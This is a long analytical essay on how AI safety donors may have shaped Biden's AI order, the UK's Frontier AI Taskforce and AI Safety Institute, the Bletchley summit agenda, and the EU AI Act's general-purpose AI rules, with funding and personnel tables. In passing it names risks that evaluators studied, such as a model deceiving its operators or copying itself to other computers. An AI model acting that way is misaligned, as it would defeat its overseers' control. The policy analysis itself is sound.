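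Fellows in the agencies are more relevant. Departments comment on drafts of an order, and a fellow at Homeland Security could have helped with comments on the sections about weapons. No public record shows that any did. Fellows had a better opportunity after October 2023, when the order gave agencies a lot of work and little time. By April 2024 the government had hired 150 people for AI roles and had met every deadline up to then. Cruz asked the Commerce Department whether borrowed staff had done the rest of the work. His Senate Commerce Committee letter also named Paul Christiano, who had by then joined the US AI Safety Institute. Cruz correctly described him as a former OpenAI employee, but Christiano had worked more recently at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that safety funders supported.

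### Did the money come first?

Matheny left the White House in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release and sixteen months before the order, so he cannot have drafted any of it as an official. If he influenced the order, he did so through people he had hired, such as Buchanan, or through RAND, which advised the White House on parts of the text.

The gifts to RAND fit the donor explanation poorly. Matheny suggested that the government track powerful computing hardware on 8 March 2023, the month before Open Philanthropy's first gift that year. But his more detailed proposal came in April, the same month as the gift, and Muehlhauser, who recommended the gift according to Open Philanthropy, published his own list of policy ideas that month too. Gifts of this size take time to arrange, and the two men may have been discussing both money and policy since the winter. Still, a training programme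 and a research fund that had only just begun can't have produced testimony given within weeks.

The $10.5 million came in the month Biden signed the order, when most of the drafting must have been over, so at most $5.5 million of the $16 million was available while officials were writing it. Nothing public suggests that RAND started spending early or avoided annoying the donor because it expected the later gift, though an organisation in that position may do either.

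CSET's funding did come early enough to matter. Open Philanthropy had committed $63 million to it before Matheny moved to the White House, and CSET had been operating for more than four years by the time of the order. Any claim that donors influenced policy through people's careers has to rest mainly on CSET, which drew much less attention than RAND in the dispute over the order.

#### What these people would have done anyway

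Matheny was prominent before CSET existed. According to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he had worked for Oxford University and the World Bank before IARPA, where he was responsible for developing advanced technologies for the intelligence services. Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reports that he led the agency from 2015 to 2018. Congress appointed him to the national AI commission in 2018, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. These two roles made him an obvious candidate for a White House post in technology and national security, even without CSET.

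Matheny's views also predate these grants. In 2007, a decade before any of them, he published an article in the journal *Risk Analysis* on reducing the risk of human extinction. Open Philanthropy said it gave money to RAND partly because it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work". It was choosing someone who already agreed with it on a good deal, so the grants do little to explain his beliefs.

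There is less evidence on the other two, Buchanan and Alstott. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had worked for his "entire career" to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. That is his own account, but he published a book on cyber conflict between states in 2017, before CSET opened. Alstott went to RAND from the White House, so the gifts to RAND can't have got him into government.

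Open Philanthropy's money probably mattered more by bringing people together. Matheny ran CSET, Zwetsloot helped to launch it, and Buchanan led one of its projects. When Matheny needed someone for AI policy at the White House, he chose Buchanan, a colleague whose work he knew. Zwetsloot got the idea for Horizon's fellowships while recruiting for CSET, where he found that people with technical knowledge but no policy experience were risky to hire and had few other ways into policy work. Without CSET, Matheny might have picked somebody else, and Horizon might never have started. Buchanan would still have been a specialist in technology and security, though, and Georgetown could have lent him to the government.

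It is unclear how much that changed the order. A different adviser with a national security background would have faced the same pressure after ChatGPT and received much the same advice from companies. The evidence from careers alone suggests that donors helped shape who worked on the policy, but we can only guess how much they affected what those people decided.

#### A tie to a company

Matheny also had a tie to Anthropic that could explain his advice without any donor's influence. In his letter to RAND, released by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz pointed out that Matheny was one of five people on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, so Matheny held that position while RAND was advising on rules that would apply to Anthropic. This role is probably at least as strong a reason to suspect bias in RAND's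 advice as Open Philanthropy's grants are, but it came too late to explain the proposals he had made in the spring.

### Schmidt Futures and the White House science office

Other donors also had people inside the government, and some were closer to the president's staff than the safety funders were. By December 2022, the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, was funding more than two dozen White House jobs, and Schmidt Futures covered the fellows' salaries, according to The Washington Times (2022), which relied on a Politico investigation. As a company, Schmidt Futures could not legally fund federal posts itself, but it could give money to a non-profit, which could then pay people under the personnel act.

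The beneficiaries were more senior than most Horizon fellows. Winters lists Marc Aidinoff, the science office's chief of staff, among the people whose salaries Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid. The office's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures. Schmidt also had a more obvious financial interest than a typical foundation, because he had invested in an AI company and in a defence contractor that sold AI to the military. Schmidt Futures replied that the office was "chronically underfunded" and that several non-profits had pooled money for fellowships across the government. In January 2023 the Republican senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of how agencies used the personnel act, nine months before anyone in Congress asked about Horizon.

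These payments also show that the source of an official's salary is an unreliable guide to their policies. Schmidt wanted faster AI development, and a group he funded dismissed protective AI rules as "virtue signaling", as Winters notes. Yet in October 2022 the science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which called for that kind of protection.

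## Staff and partners: the UK taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute

In 2023 the British government built a new AI body almost from scratch and published the names of the organisations and senior people who helped. Readers can therefore count how many of these had been supported by safety funders, which they can't do for the drafters of Biden's order.

### From adopting AI to testing it

The government's aims were mainly economic when it put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would develop "sovereign" British capabilities in large AI models and spread their use. It would spend the money on computing infrastructure and AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest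 capability Britain could develop, but largely because businesses and the public would then trust AI enough to adopt it.

The balance had shifted towards safety by 18 June, when Ian Hogarth became chair. Sunak had taken up AI safety and announced a summit, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* called safety research "a key focus" for the coming months. Hogarth was a technology investor who co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI. He had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, according to Tech Monitor, and agreed to sell his stakes in any that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

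On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), dated 19 September, ministers still listed public-sector uses of AI among its tasks. When the institute was founded in November, it took over the safety research and testing, while the technology department kept the work on public services and British capability, as Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023).

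The Center for AI Safety, by then one of the taskforce's partners, told its newsletter readers in *National Institutions for AI Safety* that the body's purpose of evaluating, discussing and mitigating AI risks "has always been the same", but the April announcement contradicts this.

The taskforce named its first partners in September, nearly three months after the turn to safety, so their work for it cannot have caused the turn, though some of them may have influenced ministers earlier. The lists of partners and staff are evidence about who carried out the decision and how.

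### Eleven partners

The official lists of partners differ. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave separate entries to four partners: ARC Evals, the security firm Trail of Bits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for AI Safety. It added that it would be "engaging with" Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and with Alstott's team at RAND. In October the government announced contracts with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty, in a notice preserved in North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). In its second progress report, published on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) added Apollo Research and OpenMined and gave a total of 11.

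The total is 11 only if Redwood and RAND count as full partners. OpenMined named the same 11 in its announcement. The trade body techUK, in *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, lists nine partners for the September report, but three of those joined in October.

Adding up the funding for ARC Evals risks counting the same money twice. In spring 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) listed about $3.2 million for the team. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) listed $1.4 million, which may overlap with the first sum. The Longtermism Fund (2023) added $220,000 in August, and the team's parent organisation already had $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy.

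Most of the other grants also came from Open Philanthropy. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a grant to the Center for AI Safety. Two later Good Ventures records list grants to the center, one for a philosophy fellowship (*Center for AI Safety*, 2023) and one for general support.

| Partner | Named in 2023 | Earlier money from safety funders |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | September | At least $3.2 million recommended for the team |
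| Center for AI Safety | September | $10.6 million, 2022–2023 |
| Redwood Research | September | $25.4 million, 2021–2023 |
| RAND | September | $5.5 million, April 2023 |
| Collective Intelligence Project | September | Not established |
| Trail of Bits | September | Not established |
| Gryphon Scientific | October | $2 million for laboratory safety, 2020 |
| Faculty | October | About $750,000 in cryptocurrency, 2018 and 2020 |
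| Advai | October | Not established |
| Apollo Research | 30 October | $1.5 million to start up, June 2023 |
| OpenMined | 30 October | $6 million, nearly all in September 2023 |

The table leaves out two October 2023 grants from Good Ventures, the $10.5 million it lists for RAND and a $1.9 million "exit grant" to the Center for AI Safety, because both recipients were already partners. The three partners marked "not established" may also have had support from safety funders, so the shares below are minimums.

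| Meaning of "funded" | Partners that qualify | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Works mainly on AI safety and had a grant from a safety funder | ARC Evals, Center for AI Safety, Redwood, Apollo | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Had any such grant for work on AI or emerging technology | The same four, RAND, OpenMined | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Had a grant from a safety funder on any subject | The same six, Gryphon | 7 of 11 (64%) |
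| Had any money from a safety donor, including payments to a company | The same seven, Faculty | 8 of 11 (73%) |

The two broadest definitions stretch the word's meaning. Good Ventures' *Gryphon Scientific* (2020) describes a three-year study of accidents in biological laboratories, which had nothing to do with AI. Faculty is a commercial AI company. Tallinn gave it 350 units of Ether and 50 Bitcoins, according to Faraday Partners' *British AI startup Faculty raises $42.5m growth round led by Apax Digital*, which also lists him as an investor in Faculty. Fortune (2020) treated the money as a donation, but also reported that Faculty had recently won seven government contracts, one without the normal bidding process. Faculty was so well known in Whitehall that it hardly needed Tallinn's help to be noticed there.

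By the fairest count, six of the 11 partners had taken safety funders' money for relevant work. The number that might not have existed, or would have been much smaller, without that money is closer to four. RAND is decades older than any of these grants and would have carried on without them.

The share alone doesn't show that donors steered the taskforce's choice of partners. Officials looking for outside groups that studied dangerous behaviour in advanced models would probably have chosen much the same ones even if they had never heard of Open Philanthropy.

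### The advisory board and the first hires

By contrast, three of the board's seven members in September were security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, had co-founded a firm that builds start-ups and was Sunak's representative for the summit. The other two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Paul Christiano.

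Christiano is the member with the clearest tie to safety funders, through the Alignment Research Center. His organisation was also the parent of ARC Evals, so the taskforce was taking advice from a man whose staff it had chosen to work with. The department's ordinary conflict-of-interest rules applied to him, but the overlap shows how few specialists there were to choose from.

| Person | Role and date of announcement | Came from |
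|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, June 2023 | Technology investment |
| Ollie Ilott | Director, September 2023 | The prime minister's private office |
| Yarin Gal | Research director, September 2023 | University of Oxford |
| David Krueger | Helped plan the research, September 2023 | University of Cambridge |
| Jade Leung | Safety protocols and governance, October 2023 | OpenAI |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Evaluation of social harms, October 2023 | Humane Intelligence, and earlier Twitter |
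| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, February 2024 | Google DeepMind, and earlier OpenAI |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director, February 2024 | University of Oxford |

None of these eight came directly from one of the funded partners. As with the partners, the answer depends on the definition. Leung counts as a company hire if classified by her last job, at OpenAI, but she had earlier helped to found GovAI, which safety funders supported.

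Donors' money is easier to see in the backgrounds of the less senior researchers. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had one specialist in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted his PhD to join in April. By September the team included people who had worked at Microsoft and DeepMind, and at the safety research groups Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. At least two of those five employers had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, and both were also partners of the taskforce. The taskforce didn't publish how many people came from each employer.

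Hogarth measured progress by adding up the team's years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three in June to 50 in September and 150 by the end of October. He said the taskforce's hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, since it could not match what companies paid. Researchers at non-profits had presumably already accepted lower salaries for the sake of the work, which would have made them easier to recruit. Hogarth also thanked AI researchers who had been urging people in their networks to join. Recruiting through networks tends to favour people who are already well connected, and donors had spent years paying for the fellowships, workshops and research groups where people working on AI safety met.

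### Who else could have done the testing

The taskforce wanted neutral third parties to test models, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework", but few existed. In its founding paper for the institute, the UK government noted that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most of this work was done inside the leading companies, where outsiders could not check the results. ARC Evals was a rare exception, having tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Donors had already funded a large part of the independent evaluation capacity available when ministers went looking for it.

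Apollo Research is probably the partner whose role owed most to a particular grant. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* (2023) records a grant for its start-up costs in June, and by 30 October the new organisation was helping the British government study the loss of human control over AI. The link is weaker for OpenMined, which had received only $28,320 from Good Ventures before September 2023. Good Ventures' *OpenMined* (2023) records a $6 million grant for auditing software that month, a few weeks before the partnership. The donor and the government may have been responding separately to the same new demand for audits.

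Besides evaluators, the taskforce needed a budget and computers, which the state provided. It also needed companies to let it test their unreleased models, which several had promised to do in June. A charity with the same staff but no government behind it would have had much less chance of getting that access.

Companies were the most obvious alternative source of people. The taskforce did hire from them, including Leung and Irving, who soon held two of its most important posts. But company staff could hardly have been independent testers while keeping their jobs, so the government would have had to hire them outright, which was slow and expensive.

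The security services and their suppliers could have covered part of the work, on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Carruthers (2023), in *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce*, wrote that Advai had "grown out of UK Ministry of Defence contracts". Heidy Khlaaf, who led the collaboration on cybersecurity at Trail of Bits, had earlier run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, argued that only governments could run some national security tests, because these need very sensitive knowledge and could expose private testers to legal trouble.

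It had fewer for the danger that a model might deceive its operators or copy itself to other computers. The funded groups were hardest to replace in this area. Universities employed people who worked on such questions, including Krueger, but an academic group would have needed time to turn its research into tests of commercial models.

We can only guess how long a replacement would have taken, but the institute's growth gives a rough idea. By February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before their release (Hogarth 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). In May it had more than 30 and published its first results. By 2026 the AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff, and its leaders came from GCHQ, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. A government with £100 million could probably have assembled a competent team without the donor-funded groups within a year or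 so, but it would have had much less to show at Bletchley in November 2023. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the real institute grew with help from the early staff and partners that the estimate leaves out.

### Did the choice of people narrow the view of risk?

Critics of the institute worry that people who came to AI through fear of catastrophe would look mainly for catastrophe and neglect harms that AI was already doing, such as bias and surveillance. Some of the record supports them. The first progress report illustrated the risks of AI with cybersecurity and biology. Chowdhury, the early hire best known for work on social harms, had left by February 2024, when Hogarth wrote that the institute would find other ways of collaborating with her. Her departure is weak evidence of a change of direction, because he announced the departure of Krueger, a safety researcher, at the same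 time. The first published test results support the critics more strongly. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), they covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models acting on their own, but included no test of effects on society.

But social harms were part of the plan from the autumn of 2023. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to design social evaluations, and societal harm was one of the four subjects of the taskforce's demonstrations at Bletchley. In its founding paper, the institute promised tests for discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy. Summerfield joined to lead this work, and the institute later published a large study in *Science* of how AI chatbots persuade people. The institute was slower, though, to publish results on social harms.

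Donors are not the only possible reason the taskforce focused narrowly on some risks. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are ordinary concerns of the security officials who filled three of the seven seats on its board, and those officials would have pressed for tests of these risks no matter who funded the taskforce's partners. The safety funders' influence is more likely to be found in the work on loss of control, since ARC Evals and Apollo specialised in it and few people in government had studied it before 2023. In February 2025 a new government narrowed the institute's focus to crime and national security, which suits the security services at least as well as it suits the donors.

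## Reconstructing a decision: why Britain called the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, eleven days before the government named Hogarth as chair of the taskforce and three months before the taskforce named any partners. Whatever persuaded him had therefore happened by early June. Ten weeks before the announcement, ministers had still said in their white paper on AI regulation that it was premature to write specific rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT.

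### From the white paper to the announcement

Officials already knew the argument about extreme risks in March. In the white paper, the UK Government planned a central team to watch for dangers that no single regulator covered. One example was "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Ministers classed these risks as "high impact but low probability". By June, the prime minister was giving them more weight.

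The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter around the same time as the white paper. Ritchie and colleagues name British signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Hogarth, then a private investor. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the letter in the Commons when he argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. Safety campaigners and ethics groups were both dissatisfied with the white paper. Tech Monitor reported that groups like the Ada Lovelace Institute, a philanthropically funded organisation on the ethics side, had criticised its lack of attention to foundation models.

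None of this had an obvious effect at first. When ministers funded the taskforce on 24 April, they still wanted it mainly to help Britain build and adopt AI.

On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, with all three among the signatories. Sunak announced the summit eight days later, timing the announcement to coincide with his visit to President Biden in Washington. He named no venue and gave no date beyond "this autumn".

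### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What we should find if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| Funded campaigns | The government changes course soon after the letters, and the summit resembles what campaigners wanted |
| Company leaders | They press the idea on Sunak before he decides, and the summit imposes nothing compulsory on them |
| Advisers | Somebody with access to Sunak takes up the subject before June |
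| Britain's search for a role after Brexit | Ministers talk mostly about British leadership, and the exact subject matters less |
| The House of Lords proposal of 2018 | Officials refer to it, or take up the same subject |

The Lords proposal is the easiest to test. In April 2018, a committee of peers suggested that Britain hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 on the ethical use of AI. Theresa May, Boris Johnson and Liz Truss all left office without holding one. The committee also wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and thought the real risks were more mundane than superintelligence. Sunak's summit took up the subject the peers had set aside, and the June announcement didn't mention the committee. Ritchie and colleagues describe the company heads as "echoing" the committee in 2023, but give no evidence that anyone had its report in mind.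 Still, the idea that Britain could host AI diplomacy was circulating in Westminster five years before Sunak adopted it.

Brexit is a better explanation. "Our departure from the EU also allows us to act more quickly", ministers wrote in the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, which also announced more scholarships and Palantir's choice of Britain for its European AI headquarters. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, told ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* that much of what happened in 2023 came from Sunak's belief in "a limited window of time to act". He said Sunak thought Britain was small and nimble enough to do what other AI powers could not. Clifford had reason to be generous to Sunak, who had appointed him. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* is less flattering and suggests that Sunak was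 also thinking about his legacy.

Britain's search for a role after Brexit explains why Sunak was receptive, and why he chose a summit over a law. It cannot explain the change between March and June 2023, because Britain had been outside the EU since January 2020. Nor does it explain why the summit was about safety, since a summit on AI in medicine would also have given Britain a role.

### Advisers with access to Sunak

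People usually associate the advisers Clifford and Hogarth with Bletchley, but both took up their official roles too late to explain the decision. Clifford said he worked on the summit for only ten weeks, so he must have started in late August. Hogarth was appointed after the announcement. Either man could have spoken to Sunak informally before then, and Hogarth had publicly warned against a race to "God-like AI" in an April essay in the Financial Times.

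Henry de Zoete was in Downing Street early enough that he could have influenced the decision to call the summit. He was the prime minister's AI adviser and led Britain's approach to AI, including the summit, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that de Zoete arrived in 2022 and had earlier worked with Altman in Silicon Valley. De Zoete told the country's most senior civil servant that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. He then arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023, Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of the prime minister's own voice.

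Dunn relied heavily on unnamed officials and was arguing in the New Statesman that AI companies had captured Westminster, so he had reason to stress their access. But if his dates are right, company executives were warning Downing Street months before the extinction statement. Ministers still published a relaxed white paper after those warnings, so the warnings can't have been enough on their own to change policy.

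### The meeting of 24 May

Accounts of the Downing Street meeting differ on whose idea the summit was. In the joint statement released that day, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the participants said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Sunak described Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion" on safeguards, but nobody mentioned a summit.

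Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 article by the journalist Vincent Manancourt, report that the three executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Theirs is the fullest history of these months, but they wrote it at GovAI, which safety funders support, and Anderljung, a co-author, had led the main paper on regulating frontier AI. They have an interest in presenting concern about such models as well founded, and their account of the two public letters leaves out who funded the organisations behind them. Yet they credit the companies with the proposal, which would not help a donor-funded group impress its donors.

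TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the opposite account. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that Sunak surprised his visitors by bringing up the risks. He then invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning for November.

This version flatters Sunak, and its dates don't fit. Sunak supposedly asked the executives why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the Center for AI Safety published that declaration six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about the signatures in advance, or the sources may have merged two conversations, in which case the invitation might also have come in the later one.

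On either account, company leaders discussed extreme risks with Sunak before the public statement appeared, so the company explanation remains plausible. Later events are also consistent with it. The companies promised "early or priority access" to their models. British officials then asked for the model weights, which the companies would not consider handing over. The officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. According to TIME, they concluded that they should put the companies' goodwill first, because their access to the models depended on it. But the industry was not united. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI".

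### The two public letters

The pause letter alone is a poor explanation for the summit. It came more than two months before the announcement, and in between the government launched a taskforce with a different purpose. Neither letter proposed a summit, so either could at most have persuaded Sunak that the problem was urgent.

The timing of the extinction statement is harder to judge. If TIME's sources are right about the invitation, Sunak had settled on a summit before the statement came out. If the executives only suggested the idea on 24 May, he had two weeks to take it up before the announcement, and the statement came out during that time. The eight days between the statement and the announcement were far too few to organise an international summit, but enough to decide to announce one without a date or a venue.

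Ministers used the statement in their June announcement, writing that dozens of experts had warned "last week" of dangers similar to pandemics or nuclear weapons. On the eve of the summit, ITPro Today also linked Sunak's case for holding it to the statement. But a government that had already decided to hold a summit would have quoted the same warning, so this is only weak evidence that the statement prompted the decision.

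The statement was also the joint work of a campaign and the companies. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded, organised it, and the heads of three competing companies gave it much of its news value. Altman had already said on his own that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", so the center did not give him the idea. It got rival executives and independent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton to say the same thing on the same day, which was much harder to dismiss as one company's publicity. If this persuaded the prime minister, he was responding to both the campaign and the companies.

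Some individuals also belong to more than one category. Hogarth signed one of the letters and then ran the government's taskforce. Elon Musk, an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, signed its letter and held a public conversation with Sunak at the end of the summit week.

Most plausibly, Sunak was looking for an international role for Britain, and company leaders, partly through de Zoete, convinced him that AI's extreme risks could provide one. The funded campaigns probably made his decision to call the summit easier to defend in public and may have hastened it. The evidence that the campaigns caused the decision is weaker than the evidence that the companies did.

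### From the risks of AI to frontier AI

The case for donors' influence is stronger for the agenda, which took shape later. In June, ministers said the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". The August announcement of the venue and dates, which Bletchley Park (2023) republished, referred to the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development". By the time of the summit, the government had defined the summit's scope precisely as the safety of foundation models at the research frontier, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*.

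In the eleven weeks between the two announcements, Hogarth took over the taskforce, Anderljung and his co-authors published their paper, and four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum. The advisers and researchers who had arrived too late to influence the decision to hold the summit could still influence its agenda.

One item on the programme, "responsible capabilities scaling", has a fairly clear origin. The term covered policies under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities as it makes them more powerful, and promises to manage any it finds. ARC Evals, a non-profit supported by donors, and the company Anthropic had both proposed such policies in 2023. The idea was new and specific, so officials are unlikely to have come up with it separately.

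Clifford said that when he visited Beijing before the summit, the risks people there wanted to discuss were "extremely similar" to those in a post on an effective altruism forum. They included models copying themselves and helping with biological or nuclear weapons. He added that he did not know how far one set of concerns had caused the other. His remark is good evidence that the effective altruism community's vocabulary had spread well beyond the groups its donors funded, but it doesn't show who introduced it to Downing Street.

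Sunak also pushed for this emphasis himself. Two weeks before the summit, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he was urging other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The Bletchley Declaration included the word "catastrophic".

### Demands that failed

Some of the campaigners' most ambitious demands came from Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI and the company Conjecture. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) sets out proposals written for the summit, although the posted version is dated later. Control AI's donors in 2023 are not established, so its demands are better evidence of what the wider safety movement wanted than of what funders paid for.

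| Demand | Made by | Result at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Center for AI Safety | Partly met: the Declaration warns of "catastrophic" harm but not of extinction |
| A six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute | Failed |
| New AI regulators, strict certification and liability rules | Future of Life Institute | Failed: each country kept its own approach |
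| Developers must prove that powerful models are safe before building them | Control AI | Failed: some governments and companies agreed to cooperate on testing |
| A global ban on training above 10²⁴ operations | Control AI | Failed |
| One international body as the only developer of the most advanced AI | Control AI | Failed |

Miotti's proposed ban would have started at a hundredth of the level at which Biden's order required companies to file a report. On his scale for judging the summit, an "adequate" result required governments to acknowledge the risk of extinction and to agree in principle on limits to further scaling and on proof of safety. The Declaration does none of these, which made the result "insufficient". He also rejected responsible scaling policies because they let companies continue until someone else shows that a model is dangerous. The movement's most radical wing was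 therefore attacking an agenda item that ARC Evals, a philanthropically funded safety group, had helped invent.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that had also received money from AI safety funders, was much more positive, calling the Declaration "real, if high-level, progress". The summit also led to a regular scientific report on AI risks, chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

Every demand for compulsory limits on companies failed, which fits all three explanations about equally well. The company explanation predicts it, but Sunak had also opposed early regulation since March, before the summit existed, and the Declaration needed the consent of 28 countries, including China. Clifford said the organisers had expected from the first day that anything truly global would be "thin".

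### The complaint of civil-society groups

Other campaigners objected that the summit was about the wrong dangers and left out the people AI already affected. A week before the summit opened, the Institute for Government (2023) noted criticism of its "narrow cast list" and its "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Invited civil-society groups urged governments to "prioritize regulation that addresses well established harms", according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Trade unions made a similar appeal in an open letter. AI experts told PoliticsHome that Sunak's planned conversation with Musk was "undemocratic".

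Deepak P's *AI Safety* (2024) explains how a focus on safety could leave present harms unaddressed. Suppose an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to her sex. The software has not crashed and nobody has hacked it, so it may pass as safe. The applicant would have to prove discrimination, which she can't do unless the system gives reasons for its decisions. The safety debate hardly touched on that kind of transparency. Deepak P worries that companies could then present harmful products as "safe AI". Ministers promised that the new institute would test for bias, but those tests would not give this applicant an explanation.

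The guest list is weak evidence that donors pushed these groups aside. Medium-sized technology companies complained to Axios that they could not take part either, because invitations went only to companies with the largest models. Once the government had chosen frontier AI as the subject, it had a reason to leave out most firms and charities. The choice of subject mattered more than the invitations, and funded researchers had a better chance of influencing it.

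The government's answer dealt mainly with attendance. Its *Matt Clifford*, published the week after the summit, listed civil-society groups among the participants. In June, it had said that the summit would build on work at the G7 and the OECD. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, develops the June point into a fuller defence, arguing that Bletchley could concentrate on extreme risks because other international bodies were already working on the social effects of AI.

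That is a fair defence of a two-day meeting but a less convincing account of British policy, because ministers offered no new law on either kind of harm. A few days before the summit, Sunak said: "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate".

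## The drafting record: general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

Britain decided in 2023 not to legislate. By then the EU had been writing its AI Act for more than two years, with a dated draft at every stage. These drafts show the month in which a duty for general-purpose AI (GPAI) first appeared and who was drafting the text at the time, but rarely who had asked for the duty.

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settle on their own version, and the three institutions then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues. The Council's presidency passes to a different country every six months, and that country writes the Council's compromise drafts.

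The Future of Life Institute, funded mainly by gifts from technology entrepreneurs, left a record of its work on the AI Act nearly as good as the governments' own. It was involved from the beginning and dated its requests. According to its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, the institute developed its position with researchers such as those at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. It also ran a website and a newsletter about the law.

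| Date | Text | Did it cover GPAI? | Who bore the duties | What the institute had asked for by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | Did not mention it | Providers and users of systems with a high-risk purpose | Comments on an earlier white paper |
| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | No, excluded it by name | Firms that put GPAI to a regulated use | August 2021: a law that accounts for AI's future risks |
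| 13 May 2022 | French presidency's draft | Yes, if high-risk uses were possible | GPAI developers, except smaller firms | March 2022: duties for all GPAI developers, with outside assessment |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's position | Yes, but left the details to the Commission | GPAI developers | October 2022: duties that apply before release |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Yes | Developers of "foundation models" | The same |
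| November 2023 | Joint paper by France, Germany and Italy | Only through codes of conduct | Developers, regulating themselves | July 2023: equal duties for all GPAI, customer checks, outside assessment, a new agency |
| 28 November 2023 | Spanish presidency's draft | Yes, in two tiers | GPAI developers, with more duties for systemic risk | The same |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Final deal | Yes, in two tiers | GPAI developers, with more duties for systemic risk | The same |

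### The draft that left general-purpose AI out

The Commission proposed to regulate AI systems by their intended purpose. A program that sorts job applications would count as high-risk because its maker intends it for hiring, and the maker would have to test and document it. A large language model has no single purpose. It can sort job applications or translate recipes, and its developer may never learn which a customer uses it for. GPT-3, the best-known model of this kind, had come out ten months before the proposal. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) attributes the mismatch to path dependence, since the Commission had settled on its approach in a white paper of February 2020 and kept to it.

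The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021. According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, its first recommendation was to account for the full and future risks of AI. One example was GPT-3's tendency to write sentences linking Muslims to violence.

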